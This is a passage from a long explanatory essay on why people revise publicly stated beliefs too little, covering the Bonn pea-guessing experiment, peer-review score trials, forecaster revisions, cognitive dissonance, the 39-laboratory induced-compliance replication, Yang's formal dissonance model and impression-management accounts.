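They also confirmed that the size of the effect depends on susceptibility to others' opinions and on closeness. People who care a great deal about others' opinions may resist persuasion because they particularly dislike being seen to change their mind. A weight-loss study showed a similar pattern in behaviour, according to figures in the blog post *Does making a public commitment work as an incentive to lose weight?*. Among people with a long-term public commitment, those more susceptible to social pressure reached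 nearly 105% of their goal on average, while the others reached 90%. The effect of closeness is harder to predict, because a close colleague's objection may be more persuasive than a stranger's, but conceding to a colleague may also be more embarrassing.

Preference for consistency is the only one of the five that is not among the effects they confirmed. Researchers measure it with the Preference for Consistency scale, which Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published in 1995. People rate their agreement with 18 statements about wanting to be consistent, wanting to appear consistent, and wanting others to be consistent. Cialdini's team hoped to explain why classic consistency effects often failed to appear, and found that high scorers showed these effects while low scorers generally did not. In one of their experiments, the scale helped predict who would agree to a large request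 after agreeing to a small one (also reported in Dolinski, 2016, *Techniques of Social Influence*).

Two experiments did not confirm that the scale predicts who is most affected by public commitment, though we might have expected it to. They don't rule this out, particularly because some of the scale's statements are about appearances. But together with the result for susceptibility, they suggest that concern about other people's opinions may matter more here than a general liking for consistency.

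### Three ways of recording the same claim

The table applies Kiesler's factors to three ways a researcher might record a claim. The scores run from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and are inferences from the theory, not measurements.

| Factor (inferred scores) | Private note | Signed forum post | Named post series with followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Important to the author | 1 | 2 | 3 |
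| Hard to undo | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Repeated | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Freely chosen | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The note gets a point for explicitness because it is unambiguous, even though nobody else will read it. The single post gets a point for repetition because authors usually restate their claims when they answer comments. The series scores highest for difficulty of undoing because withdrawing the first post would also undermine the later ones. It loses a point for freedom because readers waiting for the next instalment put some pressure on the author to write it. Freedom arguably deserves extra weight, since Kiesler considered it the most important factor. But the series would still score higher than the single post unless freedom counted at least five times as much as each other factor.

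## Stating an estimate before the evidence arrives

Measuring under-revision directly requires a question with a known answer, first estimates that are usually wrong, and new information that is usually more accurate. The line experiment and the studies of opinions each lacked at least one of these. Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 working paper reports an experiment that met all three requirements, in which students at the University of Bonn guessed how many peas were in a bowl.

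### Guessing peas

Twenty-eight students guessed the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. A guess within 5% of that earned €10, and every 5 percentage points of error cost 50 cents, so a guess 17% off earned €8.50. Each student wrote down a guess, raised a hand, and waited for the experimenter to come over and record it. The experimenter then announced that he had some helpful information and gave them a sheet explaining that the average of many people's estimates is often close to the truth, and that another group, also paid for accuracy, had guessed 2,615 on average. The students could then revise their guesses, and only the final figure counted towards their pay. Another 26 students looked at the bowl for about as long, read the same sheet, and gave a single estimate. Neither group knew beforehand that help was coming.

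The sheet deserved a lot of weight. If one student's guess is about as reliable as another's, the best way to combine it with the average of n earlier guesses is to count it as one more guess:

final estimate = (n × group average + own guess) / (n + 1)

The other group had 61 members, so a student who first guessed 1,000 should have moved to about 2,589. The sheet didn't give the group's size, but even a student who assumed it had only nine members should have moved to about 2,450. A student with good reason to think herself unusually accurate could have moved less, but few had such a reason, since only 5 of the 28 first guesses were closer to the truth than the group's figure of 2,615.

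Many students hardly changed their estimates. Those who did moved towards 2,615, but only about 28% of the students who had recorded a guess finished within 300 peas of it, compared with 54% of the others. On average, students who had recorded a guess finished 464 peas further from 2,615 than the others did, and 512 peas further from the correct answer. The 512-pea difference is 17% of the correct answer, so it cost them about €1.70 each.

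The comparison group, who had recorded nothing, didn't use the information fully either. Nearly half of these students gave final estimates more than 300 peas away from the figure on the sheet. Recording a guess therefore seems to have increased an existing tendency to underuse the information, much as the stubborn author's 60% goes beyond ordinary sluggishness.

The sample was small, and the final estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800. For the distance from 2,615, the p-value was below .02 in a regression but only below .07 in a rank test, which gives less weight to extreme guesses. For the distance from the truth, it was below .01 in the regression and below .03 in the rank test. If the first p-value was close to .02, the 95% confidence interval for the 464-pea difference runs from roughly 75 to 850, so the true effect could be slight or very large. There were also only four sessions, and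 everyone in a session probably followed the same procedure, because the students sat around one bowl and the experimenter spoke to the whole room. If so, anything peculiar to one session could look like an effect of commitment.

### Why the students kept their guesses

Unlike the others, the students who recorded a guess had worked out a number, written it down and shown it to the experimenter. Falk and Zimmermann assumed that the others had also formed an estimate but kept it to themselves. If some of the others only looked at the bowl, 2,615 was the first definite figure they had, and we'd expect their final estimates to be close to it. The experiment would then show the effect of having an estimate more than the effect of stating one.

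Alternatively, students who had to state a guess may have tried harder and so had more reason to trust it. Falk and Zimmermann replied that greater effort should have produced better guesses, but these students ended up less accurate. Their reply is less convincing if effort mainly makes people more confident rather than more accurate, which seems quite possible in a task that most people do badly.

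They also ruled out anchoring, but the usual definition is broader than theirs. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) note in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* that the starting value can be a person's own partial calculation. By this definition, a student who starts from her own guess of 1,000 and adjusts too little shows an anchoring effect, whether or not she wants to be consistent.

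The 2011 paper favoured reputation as the explanation. The students' only audience was the experimenter, since they sat too far apart to read one another's sheets. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018, *Economic Journal*) again reports that people end up with substantially less accurate beliefs if they have to write down an estimate before receiving further information, but its abstract attributes the effect to "an internal desire to act consistently". This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because the earlier account had allowed for people wanting to look strong to themselves. The change matters for the researcher in our example, because an internal desire could make a "70%" in a private notebook hard to abandon, while concern for reputation should mainly affect a published one.

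The explanations make different predictions about when the effect should remain. The answers below are inferences from each explanation, not results.

| Explanation | Nobody else sees the first estimate | The first estimate is somebody else's | People think equally hard but state nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to be consistent with oneself | Remains | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Reputation with others | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
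| Anchoring | Remains | Remains | Remains if they settle on a number |
| Effort | Remains | Disappears | Remains |

Evidence for an internal wish to be consistent therefore requires all three comparisons. If the effect remained when nobody else saw the first estimate, that would count against reputation as the explanation, but anchoring and effort could still explain it.

Even a casual statement can have a lasting effect. In another experiment in the 2011 paper, Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 students a questionnaire. Half of the students got an extra question asking how much they would give to charity if they received €15, and they answered €4.27 on average. Afterwards, all the students received €15 and a list of eight well-known charities. Those who had seen the question gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 among those who had not (p below .03). Almost two thirds of the students who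 had seen the question gave exactly the amount they had named. Falk and Zimmermann suspect that the list made people more generous by making giving more concrete. If so, the students who had already named an amount responded less to the list, even though their answers had been hypothetical.

### When holding on helps

In both the pea experiment and Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, the later information was other people's answers. Sticking to a recorded answer made people more accurate in the line experiment, where the others were plainly wrong, but less accurate in the pea experiment, where the others' average was usually better than a student's own guess.

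A simple formula covers both cases:

final estimate = first estimate + w × (new figure − first estimate)

Here w is the share of the distance that a person moves towards the new figure, and commitment lowers it. A student who first guesses 1,800 peas finishes at about 2,530 if she moves nine tenths of the way to 2,615, but at about 2,045 if she moves only three tenths, which is more than twice as far from the true count of 3,000. For a student who first guesses 2,900, the same values of w give about 2,645 and 2,815, so the smaller move leaves her closer to the truth, but neither student knows whether a smaller move will help her.

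Commitment preserves a person's first judgment, which helps if that judgment was better than the information that came later and harms if it was worse. An author who has spent a year on a question may well know more than most commenters, in which case some resistance to their objections is useful. But a first post about ideas that are still forming has often had little outside checking, so the comments may contain the best information the author has received so far.

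The Bonn students all received the same sheet, whereas an author can choose which comments to read carefully. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had people make a preliminary decision and then select further information about it. In earlier experiments, people who saw all the available pieces at once preferred those that supported their decision. Jonas and colleagues found a stronger preference when the pieces appeared one after another. They attributed the increase to greater commitment, arguing that people who see information in sequence focus more on their decision. Forum comments also arrive in sequence, so this effect may add to an author's resistance to changing position. However, the comparison was between ways of presenting information, so it provides little evidence about whether a public decision is harder to change than a private one.

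### Peer reviewers and their first scores

At many computer science conferences, expert reviewers score a paper before reading the authors' reply and can then revise the score, but they usually don't. In figures that Liu and colleagues collected, reviewers changed their scores in 9.8% of reviews at NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, and 13% of scores changed at ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Reviewers may be holding on to their first scores, or most replies may be unconvincing.

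Liu and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether reviewers' first scores influence their revised ones. They recruited 108 PhD students and PhD holders who had recently published in computer science. Each reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops, in a half-hour video call. An animated graph showed the paper's main result. For half of the reviewers, the animation was stuck on its first frame, which showed the tool raising a rating from 2.21 to only 2.23 on a five-point scale. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that they had seen no animation and asked them to reload the page. The working graph showed a rise to 2.63, and the reviewers could then revise any part of their review. The other 54 reviewers saw the working graph from the start. If first scores have no influence,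 the revised scores should match those of this second group.

| Mean score | Overall (1–10) | Evaluation (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision, frozen graph | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| After revision, working graph | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Reviewers who saw only the working graph | 6.04 | 2.35 |

The evaluation score measures how well a paper's evidence supports its conclusions, so the graph should affect it most. After revision, neither score differed significantly from the comparison group's (p = .61 for both), and the evaluation score was slightly higher.

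The result for the evaluation score is more informative than the result for the overall score. Liu and colleagues express each difference as the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the comparison group gave a higher score than one from the other group, so 50% means no difference. For the evaluation score, it fell from 64% before revision to 49% afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 59%, so reviewers probably closed much of the gap. For the overall score, it fell from 59% to 50%, but the interval runs from 40% to 61%, so reviewers may have closed none of the gap.

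The scores also varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected when they chose the sample size. With that much variation, two groups of 54 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points in the overall score. The whole gap before revision was about half a point, so the trial could easily have missed a real reluctance to revise.

Of the 54 reviewers who could revise their scores, 28 changed none. Many may have had no need to, because scores were whole numbers and the comparison group had scored the paper only half a point higher overall. For the same reason, the low rates of revision at real conferences are weak evidence that reviewers revise too little.

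In an exploratory analysis, the 41 more confident reviewers in each group gave the same mean overall score, 6.00. Among the 13 less confident reviewers in each group, those who revised ended with a mean of 5.62, compared with 6.15 in the comparison group. These samples are too small to rely on, but the results don't fit the idea, supported by Gopinath and Nyer's work with consumers, that people who are more certain are less likely to change their positions.

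The result probably differs from the pea experiment partly because the frozen graph made a low first score reasonable, so reviewers could raise it without admitting a mistake. Falk and Zimmermann similarly argue in their 2011 paper that changing one's position doesn't look weak when the circumstances have clearly changed. A student who abandons a guess of 1,000 peas can't point to such a change, and neither can an author who concedes a flaw in a published argument. The null result is therefore more relevant to an author who revises after a new experiment than to one who revises after an objection they could have anticipated.

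Reviewers in the trial also had almost no audience, because Liu and colleagues deliberately left out other reviewers and the senior reviewers who oversee them. They suggest that reviewers may defend a first position to protect their image when colleagues can read their reviews. The trial tests whether recording a score makes reviewers less likely to change it, but it cannot show whether publicity makes any difference.

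A trial at the UAI 2022 conference came closer to testing the effect of publicity. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned reviewers and papers to discussions in which reviewers were either anonymous or could see one another's names. This kind of comparison could show whether being identifiable to colleagues makes reviewers defend their scores. Reviewers in both conditions had already submitted a score, so the comparison could not show the effect of recording one.

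*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first argument in a discussion has a disproportionate influence. Liu and colleagues report that the trial found no evidence that it does. So if stating a position first does make reviewers' views harder to change, it seems more likely to affect the reviewer who stated it than the others.

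### Psychologists and forecasters

The psychologists in McDiarmid's study, who revised their beliefs too little after seeing replication results, had all recorded an estimate first. The study had no comparison group like the one in the pea experiment, so we can't tell how much they would have revised their beliefs if they had recorded nothing. Some of the shortfall may come from a general tendency to revise too little, which people also show with playing cards.

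The psychologists moved too little both when the replications should have raised their confidence and when they should have lowered it. According to UC Merced, the amount they moved also did not depend on whether the results matched their expectations. This counts against the explanation that they were defending favourite effects, because they would then probably have welcomed good news and resisted bad news. But somebody attached to a number they have written down would probably resist moving it in either direction, as the psychologists did, so the study doesn't rule out a pull towards the recorded estimate.

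The size of the shortfall also depends on how much the psychologists should have trusted the replications. McDiarmid's Bayesian standard assumes the results are reliable, so a psychologist with good reasons to doubt them should revise their beliefs less. Such doubts could be self-serving, but the study found no evidence that psychologists judged replications more harshly when doing so would have protected their existing beliefs.

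Professional forecasters have a stronger reason to worry about revising in public, because clients can compare each forecast with the last. Economists can test for reluctance to revise without knowing what forecasters privately believe, because if a forecaster uses all the available information each time, her previous revision should not help anyone predict the next. Suppose bad news lowers a forecaster's real expectation of next year's growth from 2% to 1%, but each month she publishes only half of the remaining change. Her forecasts will be 1.5%, 1.25% and 1.125%, and after the first cut anybody could predict the next. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of this kind in 1987 and found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

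Such a pattern shows that the published forecasts adjusted too slowly, but not whether the forecaster changed her mind at once and concealed it or was slow to change her mind. Averages across forecasters are even harder to interpret. If forecasters learn the news in different months, the average will move gradually even if each of them revises fully. To separate reluctance to revise publicly from slowness to change their minds, researchers would need private forecasts made by the same people on the same dates as the published ones.

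## Dissonance and self-justification as the internal explanation

Falk and Zimmermann later attributed the results of the pea experiment to an internal desire to act consistently, an idea with a long history in psychology. Its best-known form is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts by changing one of them. If Festinger was right, people can resist good evidence even when nobody is watching.

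The researcher with three published posts has argued that a claim is true, and a commenter then raises a serious objection. The thoughts "I told people this was true" and "this is probably false" would conflict, which is unpleasant, particularly for somebody who takes pride in being careful. The researcher would resolve the conflict by changing whatever is easiest to change. The posts and the objection are already public, so this is usually the researcher's estimate of how much weight the objection deserves. Lowering that estimate to escape the conflict is self-justification, or changing one's beliefs so that one's past statements or acts look reasonable.

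Discounting the objection is only one response the theory allows. Conceding the point would also end the conflict, and may be easier if the claim is minor. The author could also decide that the claim never mattered much, or blame the discomfort on a bad night's sleep. Dissonance theory predicts under-revision only if discounting the objection is easier than these alternatives, and it gives no way to measure this beforehand.

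### Bem's alternative

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. It holds that people often have only a vague sense of what they believe, so they work it out from what they have said and done, much as an observer would. An author who wonders how confident they are in a claim might reason that they must be fairly sure of it, since they have written three posts in its favour.

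Bem supported this by describing dissonance experiments to people who had not taken part and asking them to guess the participants' attitudes. These observers had no conflict of their own to resolve, yet their guesses followed the pattern of the real results. Inference alone could therefore have produced the results, though this does not show that it did.

An author who reasons in this way counts the same reasons twice, because the posts express reasons that the author had already used to reach 70%. The two theories also suggest different remedies. If Bem is right, a dated note of the original estimate and the reasons for it should help, because the author could consult the note instead of inferring a belief from the posts. If Festinger is right, the note may only give the author another statement to stay consistent with.

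### The one-dollar experiment

Most of the evidence for dissonance comes from induced-compliance experiments, in which researchers get people to say something they don't believe and then measure what they believe. The most famous is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Students spent an hour on deliberately tedious tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 (roughly $200 today) to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told nobody anything. Each of the three groups had 20 students. Afterwards, an interviewer who appeared unconnected with the experiment asked all the students for their real opinions.

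| Group | How enjoyable (−5 to +5) | How scientifically important (0 to 10) | Willing to do a similar study (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.45 | 5.60 | −0.62 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | 5.18 | −0.25 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 | 6.45 | +1.20 |

Festinger and Carlsmith argued that students paid only $1, who had little outside reason to lie, reduced the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. Only the enjoyment ratings differed significantly between the two paid groups. Bem's theory fits equally well, because an observer has more reason to believe someone who was paid $1 to praise a task than someone who was paid $20.

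A large payment could also have made students suspicious of the experiment. Because of such alternative explanations, researchers stopped varying the payment and began to vary how free people felt to refuse. In the version that became standard, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that writing it is voluntary and just tells the others to begin. Those who feel free to refuse should have less excuse for what they wrote, so their opinions should move further towards it.

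### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this version on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations with ten people per condition. The replication was a registered report, so reviewers approved its design and main analyses before data collection began. Teams at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 were included in the main analysis. Most of the others were excluded under planned criteria because they guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the same university the following year.

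The students believed a university committee wanted arguments about a possible policy change, which at nearly every site was a rise in tuition fees. They had up to five minutes to write. One group was reminded that they could refuse, signed a form confirming that they understood, and wrote in favour of the change. A second group did the same writing without the reminder. A third group got the reminder but wrote about other topics that future committees should consider. At most sites, students had also rated the policy at least a week earlier.

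| Group | Felt free to decline | Support before | Support after | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, no reminder | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

All ratings are on scales from 1 to 9. The earlier ratings and the changes come from the roughly 2,700 students who answered both times, so the columns don't subtract exactly.

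The first two groups wrote the same kind of essay, so comparing them tests whether free choice matters. The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in support after the essay was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Two meta-analyses had estimated the typical effect in such experiments at 0.81 and 0.51. Even the top of the new interval is less than a tenth of the smaller estimate, so the replication is strong evidence against an effect of either size.

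The first and third groups both had the reminder, so comparing them shows the effect of writing against one's own view. Students who argued for the policy opposed it less than those who wrote a neutral essay, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), or about half a point on the scale, but on average they still strongly opposed it. The neutral group had also become less opposed since the first survey, possibly because students who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. About half of the one-point change in the other groups would therefore probably have happened without arguing for the policy.

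The second comparison doesn't establish that dissonance caused the change. The students who argued for higher fees spent several minutes thinking of reasons for them, and may have found some of those reasons persuasive. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. They are more doubtful about self-perception, because the students who argued for higher fees reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted from writing than the neutral group did, and Bem's theory doesn't involve either feeling. But people can feel uncomfortable while writing an essay and still infer their attitude from what they wrote.

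Among students who had the reminder and wrote for the policy, the most uncomfortable finished with the least favourable attitudes, whereas we might expect the opposite if discomfort had caused the change. Statistically adjusting for discomfort also slightly widened the gap between this group and the neutral group, when it should have narrowed it. A plausible reason is that strong opponents of higher fees both disliked writing the essay and were hard to persuade. Students also reported their attitudes before their feelings, so any change of attitude might already have relieved some of the discomfort. Because these analyses were exploratory, they are only weak evidence against dissonance, but they do not support it.

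### The critics and the reply

Critics of the replication focused on the group that had no reminder. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that these students rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, both groups that argued for the policy may have experienced dissonance, which would explain why they changed by the same amount and by more than the neutral group.

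Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found that students in the group without a reminder felt freer than their counterparts in most earlier experiments. But in nine earlier studies, the corresponding group had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted those results as supporting dissonance theory.

The objection also depends on how choice affects dissonance. If dissonance increases gradually with how free students feel, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least a small difference in attitude. The objection succeeds only if dissonance is close to all-or-nothing and students in both groups felt free enough to pass the threshold. According to Sleegers and colleagues, dissonance researchers have never agreed on which is right.

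Another group of critics, Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer also supported it more. They considered this consistent with dissonance theory. However, nobody had assigned students to feel more or less free, so something else may explain the link. A student who strongly opposes higher fees might both feel pushed into writing the essay and refuse to change their mind. Pauer and colleagues also found the opposite relationship in the neutral group, which the theory doesn't explain. And they assumed that the effect of freedom is gradual, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that both groups had passed a threshold.

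*Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* raises the more practical objection that the original report mentions no trial run of the procedure before 39 teams used it, so a small flaw could have affected every site. The researchers had tested 15 possible essay topics beforehand, but this is different from testing the whole procedure. A trial run could have revealed, for example, that students without the reminder felt fairly free. But it is harder to see how a general flaw, such as students not taking the task seriously, could have removed the effect of choice while leaving the effect of the essay.

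Other critics suggested that the pandemic or the length of the essays could explain the result. Sleegers and colleagues doubt that anyone would have raised these points if the replication had succeeded. They also worry that dissonance theory already allows so many ways of reducing discomfort that adding more conditions could make it impossible to refute. They tested one widely used procedure and don't claim to have refuted the theory. They think other procedures may still provide good evidence for it.

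The original evidence was also weaker than its quantity suggests. Sleegers and colleagues list just over 100 earlier induced-compliance studies, none preregistered. Many had between 10 and 20 people per condition, and none averaged more than 70. With 15 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, so experiments of this size mostly miss modest effects and exaggerate those they find. If journals also preferred positive results, we would expect roughly the same long list of successes even if choice had little or no effect.

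### What happened when the prophecy failed

The claim that people become more committed to a publicly held belief when events prove it wrong comes largely from a case study. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their assistants joined the group under false pretences. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, committed members kept their belief and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. They argued that these members had given up too much to admit a mistake, and that every new convert would make the belief easier to hold.

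Recent archival research contradicts this account. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed papers, argues that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date of the flood. After the date passed, according to Kelly, Martin recanted, the group stopped seeking converts, and it dissolved. If Kelly is right, the members did roughly the opposite of what the book describes. Kelly also reports that the researchers interfered with what they were studying, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority within the group.

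A commentary on the replication debate, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, combines this archival work with research on other prophetic movements and concludes that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. This conclusion doesn't depend on a single group, but a group can break up while some members go on believing. The commentary also cites studies of conscripts, who did not come to justify their service as induced compliance would predict, and of college fraternities, where harsh initiations did not predict greater solidarity. The conscript studies are weaker evidence against dissonance than they may appear, because people who had no choice about serving already have an excuse. The fraternity studies are a fairer test because members choose to join.

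*When Prophecy Fails* is therefore poor evidence that researchers will become more confident when somebody refutes them. But a flood that doesn't come is an unusually clear refutation, while a researcher can usually find something to dispute in an objection to their research agenda. The collapse of Martin's group doesn't rule out that people revise too little when the evidence is open to interpretation.

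### A formal version

Economists have tried to state self-justification precisely enough to calculate its effects. In *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, Yang models a person who makes a decision, adjusts their beliefs to feel better about it, and then uses those beliefs to make another decision. Adjusting the beliefs makes the past decision look better, but moving away from what the person has reason to believe is also uncomfortable.

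In one version of the model, the person first updates correctly on new evidence and then distorts the result. Let q be the correct probability that the claim is true and p the probability the person ends up believing. Let g be how much better the past decision turns out if the claim is true than if it is false, and let θ be the weight the person puts on feeling good about the decision. If we leave out later decisions, the person chooses p to make this as large as possible:

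θ × g × p − [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when p equals q and rises slowly at first, then faster. At the best value of p, a slightly rosier belief would add exactly as much cost as comfort, which happens when

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + θ × g

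In terms of odds, this is

distorted odds = correct odds × e^(θ × g)

This agrees with the general solution in Yang's paper. After the objection in the opening example, the correct odds were 0.583, or about 37%. If θ and g are both 1, the distorted odds are 0.583 × 2.718 = 1.59, or about 61%. A comfort weight of 1 can't be interpreted without the value of g, because only their product affects the belief.

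The best compromise is 61%. Moving there from 37% adds 0.245 units of comfort with a penalty of 0.123, for a net gain of 0.122. Moving all the way to 80% would add 0.432 units of comfort with a penalty of 0.390, for a net gain of only about 0.04.

| θ × g | Belief after the objection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 2 | 81% |

The result for θ × g = 1 is very close to the 60% at which the stubborn author stopped, but this is no evidence for the model, because the model can produce any final belief above 37% given the right value of θ × g. At 1.39, the wish for comfort cancels the objection. Above that, the author ends up more confident than the original 70%, even though the objection was a good one.

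The model also predicts that publishing raises an author's confidence before any objection arrives. Comfort multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the evidence is, so it doesn't make the author less responsive to new evidence. If the author honestly believed 70% before publishing, publishing alone should raise the odds from 2.33 to 6.34, or about 86%. The objection then divides the odds by four, as it should, which lowers the author's confidence to 61%. Someone comparing that with the published 70% would think the author had barely responded to the objection, because they wouldn't see the earlier rise to 86%. The racetrack bettors who were more confident just after placing a bet than just before fit this pattern. Asking authors for their confidence shortly before and shortly after they publish would test the prediction directly.

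Strong evidence limits distortion. An objection that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is false should lower the author's confidence to 2.3%, and the same wish for comfort raises that to only 6%. Higher stakes, meaning a larger g, increase distortion. Someone who has built a career on an agenda should therefore distort more than someone who tried it for a month, even if both care equally about feeling good about their decisions.

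Yang's model covers only discomfort at the thought that a past decision may turn out badly. Yang explicitly excludes the discomfort of meeting information that contradicts one's beliefs, which is the third of the four steps described earlier. Yang also extends the model to explain why people would justify a free choice more than an assigned one, arguing that they do so because a bad free choice reflects on their competence. This extension predicts a difference between free and assigned choices even when the direct losses from a bad choice are tiny, but Vaidis and colleagues found no such difference in their experiment.

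### Defending a view one already holds

Students in induced-compliance experiments say something they don't believe, so any conflict begins as soon as they say it. A researcher who publishes an agenda usually believes it, so the conflict begins only when good evidence against it arrives. The replication didn't test the second situation, so it neither refutes nor supports the claim that people justify their sincere statements by discounting objections.

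The replication does weaken a related claim, that people are more committed to statements they make freely. This idea is central to Kiesler's theory and to his experiment with Sakumura on payment. That experiment is more relevant to our author than the replication, because its participants spoke in favor of views they already held. But it was a single study from the 1960s, and its reasoning is close to the reasoning that the results from 39 laboratories did not support. We should therefore be less confident that a researcher who chose an agenda will be more attached to it than one whose employer assigned it.

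The effect of writing the essay is more robust, and it matters most when authors argue for more than they believe. An author who is 60% confident in a claim may still write a one-sided post because it is easier to follow. The replication suggests that writing it could move the author somewhat towards the stronger claim, whether or not anybody pressed them to write it. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because the students wrote for five minutes about a policy they strongly opposed, while an author may spend weeks on a claim they already find plausible.

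In such cases, self-perception may be a better explanation than dissonance. Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed in 1977 that people infer their attitudes from their statements when a statement is close to what they already think, and experience dissonance when it is far from what they can accept. This is a sensible way to reconcile the two theories, and it would mean that Bem's self-perception theory applies to most research posts. However, their experiment had only 48 participants in six conditions, so its sample is small, like those in the rest of the early literature.

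There is better evidence that people revise their beliefs too little after stating them sincerely, as in the pea experiment, than that discomfort is the cause. To test this, researchers could show strong contrary evidence to people who have published an estimate and to people who see the same estimate under somebody else's name, then measure their discomfort and how strong they judge the evidence to be. If self-justification is responsible, those who published the estimate should judge the evidence weaker, and the difference should shrink when they can blame their discomfort on something else.

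## Looking consistent to others as the social explanation

Dissonance and self-perception both explain how an author might come to believe a claim more strongly than the evidence supports. But an author who writes "60%" after a serious objection may have privately changed their mind and be hiding it to avoid looking unreliable. Psychologists call this impression management, which means choosing what to say to influence how others see you.

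James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma challenged dissonance research in a 1971 paper, *Cognitive Dissonance: Private Ratiocination or Public Spectacle?* They argued that people mainly want to appear consistent, because others tend to trust and respect consistent people. A student who praises a dull task for $1 and later calls it fairly enjoyable may be reporting an attitude that suits the occasion, without having changed their mind. *Opinion conformity as an impression management tactic* summarises the claim as people trying to look rational, consistent and attractive to the experimenter when the situation makes them look otherwise.

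### Explaining away an awkward act

In *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980) explained how this would happen. Most induced-compliance experiments get people to do something that looks bad, such as misleading a stranger about a dull task. People can repair the damage with an excuse, which denies responsibility, or with a justification, which admits responsibility but denies that the act did harm. If the experimenter has just reminded a student that they could refuse, the student can't plausibly claim to have had no choice. But they can still say that the task wasn't so dull, so they hardly lied.

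A student can pass off a new attitude as the one they held all along only because the experimenter doesn't know what they thought beforehand. An author who has published "70%" can't do this, because any reader can compare the new figure with the old one. The same wish to look good should therefore lead students to report a changed attitude but authors to report an unchanged one.

Schlenker and colleagues also predicted that a large payment would increase attitude change if it looked like a bribe. A large payment normally gives people less to justify, but when it looks like a bribe, they need to show that they meant what they said. Three experiments supported this. When the context drew attention to bribery, people who received more money reported more attitude change, and otherwise they reported less. People also reported more change when they thought that those reading their answers had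 seen what they did.

The bribery experiments suggest an exception to Kiesler and Sakumura's view that payment weakens commitment. A researcher paid by a company that obviously benefits from the conclusion has a reason to insist, at least in public, that they believe it.

The replication in 39 laboratories is also a problem for this account, which predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their views more. They didn't. Its defenders could reply that most of the students had rated the policy a week or more earlier and may have thought that a sudden change would look suspicious. But that would explain the result only if the students expected somebody to compare their answers.

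### Taking away the chance to pretend

If people are only pretending to have changed their minds, the change should disappear when they think pretending won't work. Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi tested this in 1978 with a fake lie detector that psychologists call the bogus pipeline. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant and stages a demonstration in which the machine seems to detect the participant's real attitudes. Afterwards, the participant believes that lying risks the embarrassment of being caught.

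According to secondary accounts, participants wrote essays against their own views, arguing that toothbrushing was harmful. Those who then filled in an ordinary questionnaire had moved towards the position in their essays, but those connected to the machine had not. Tedeschi's theory predicts this result, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

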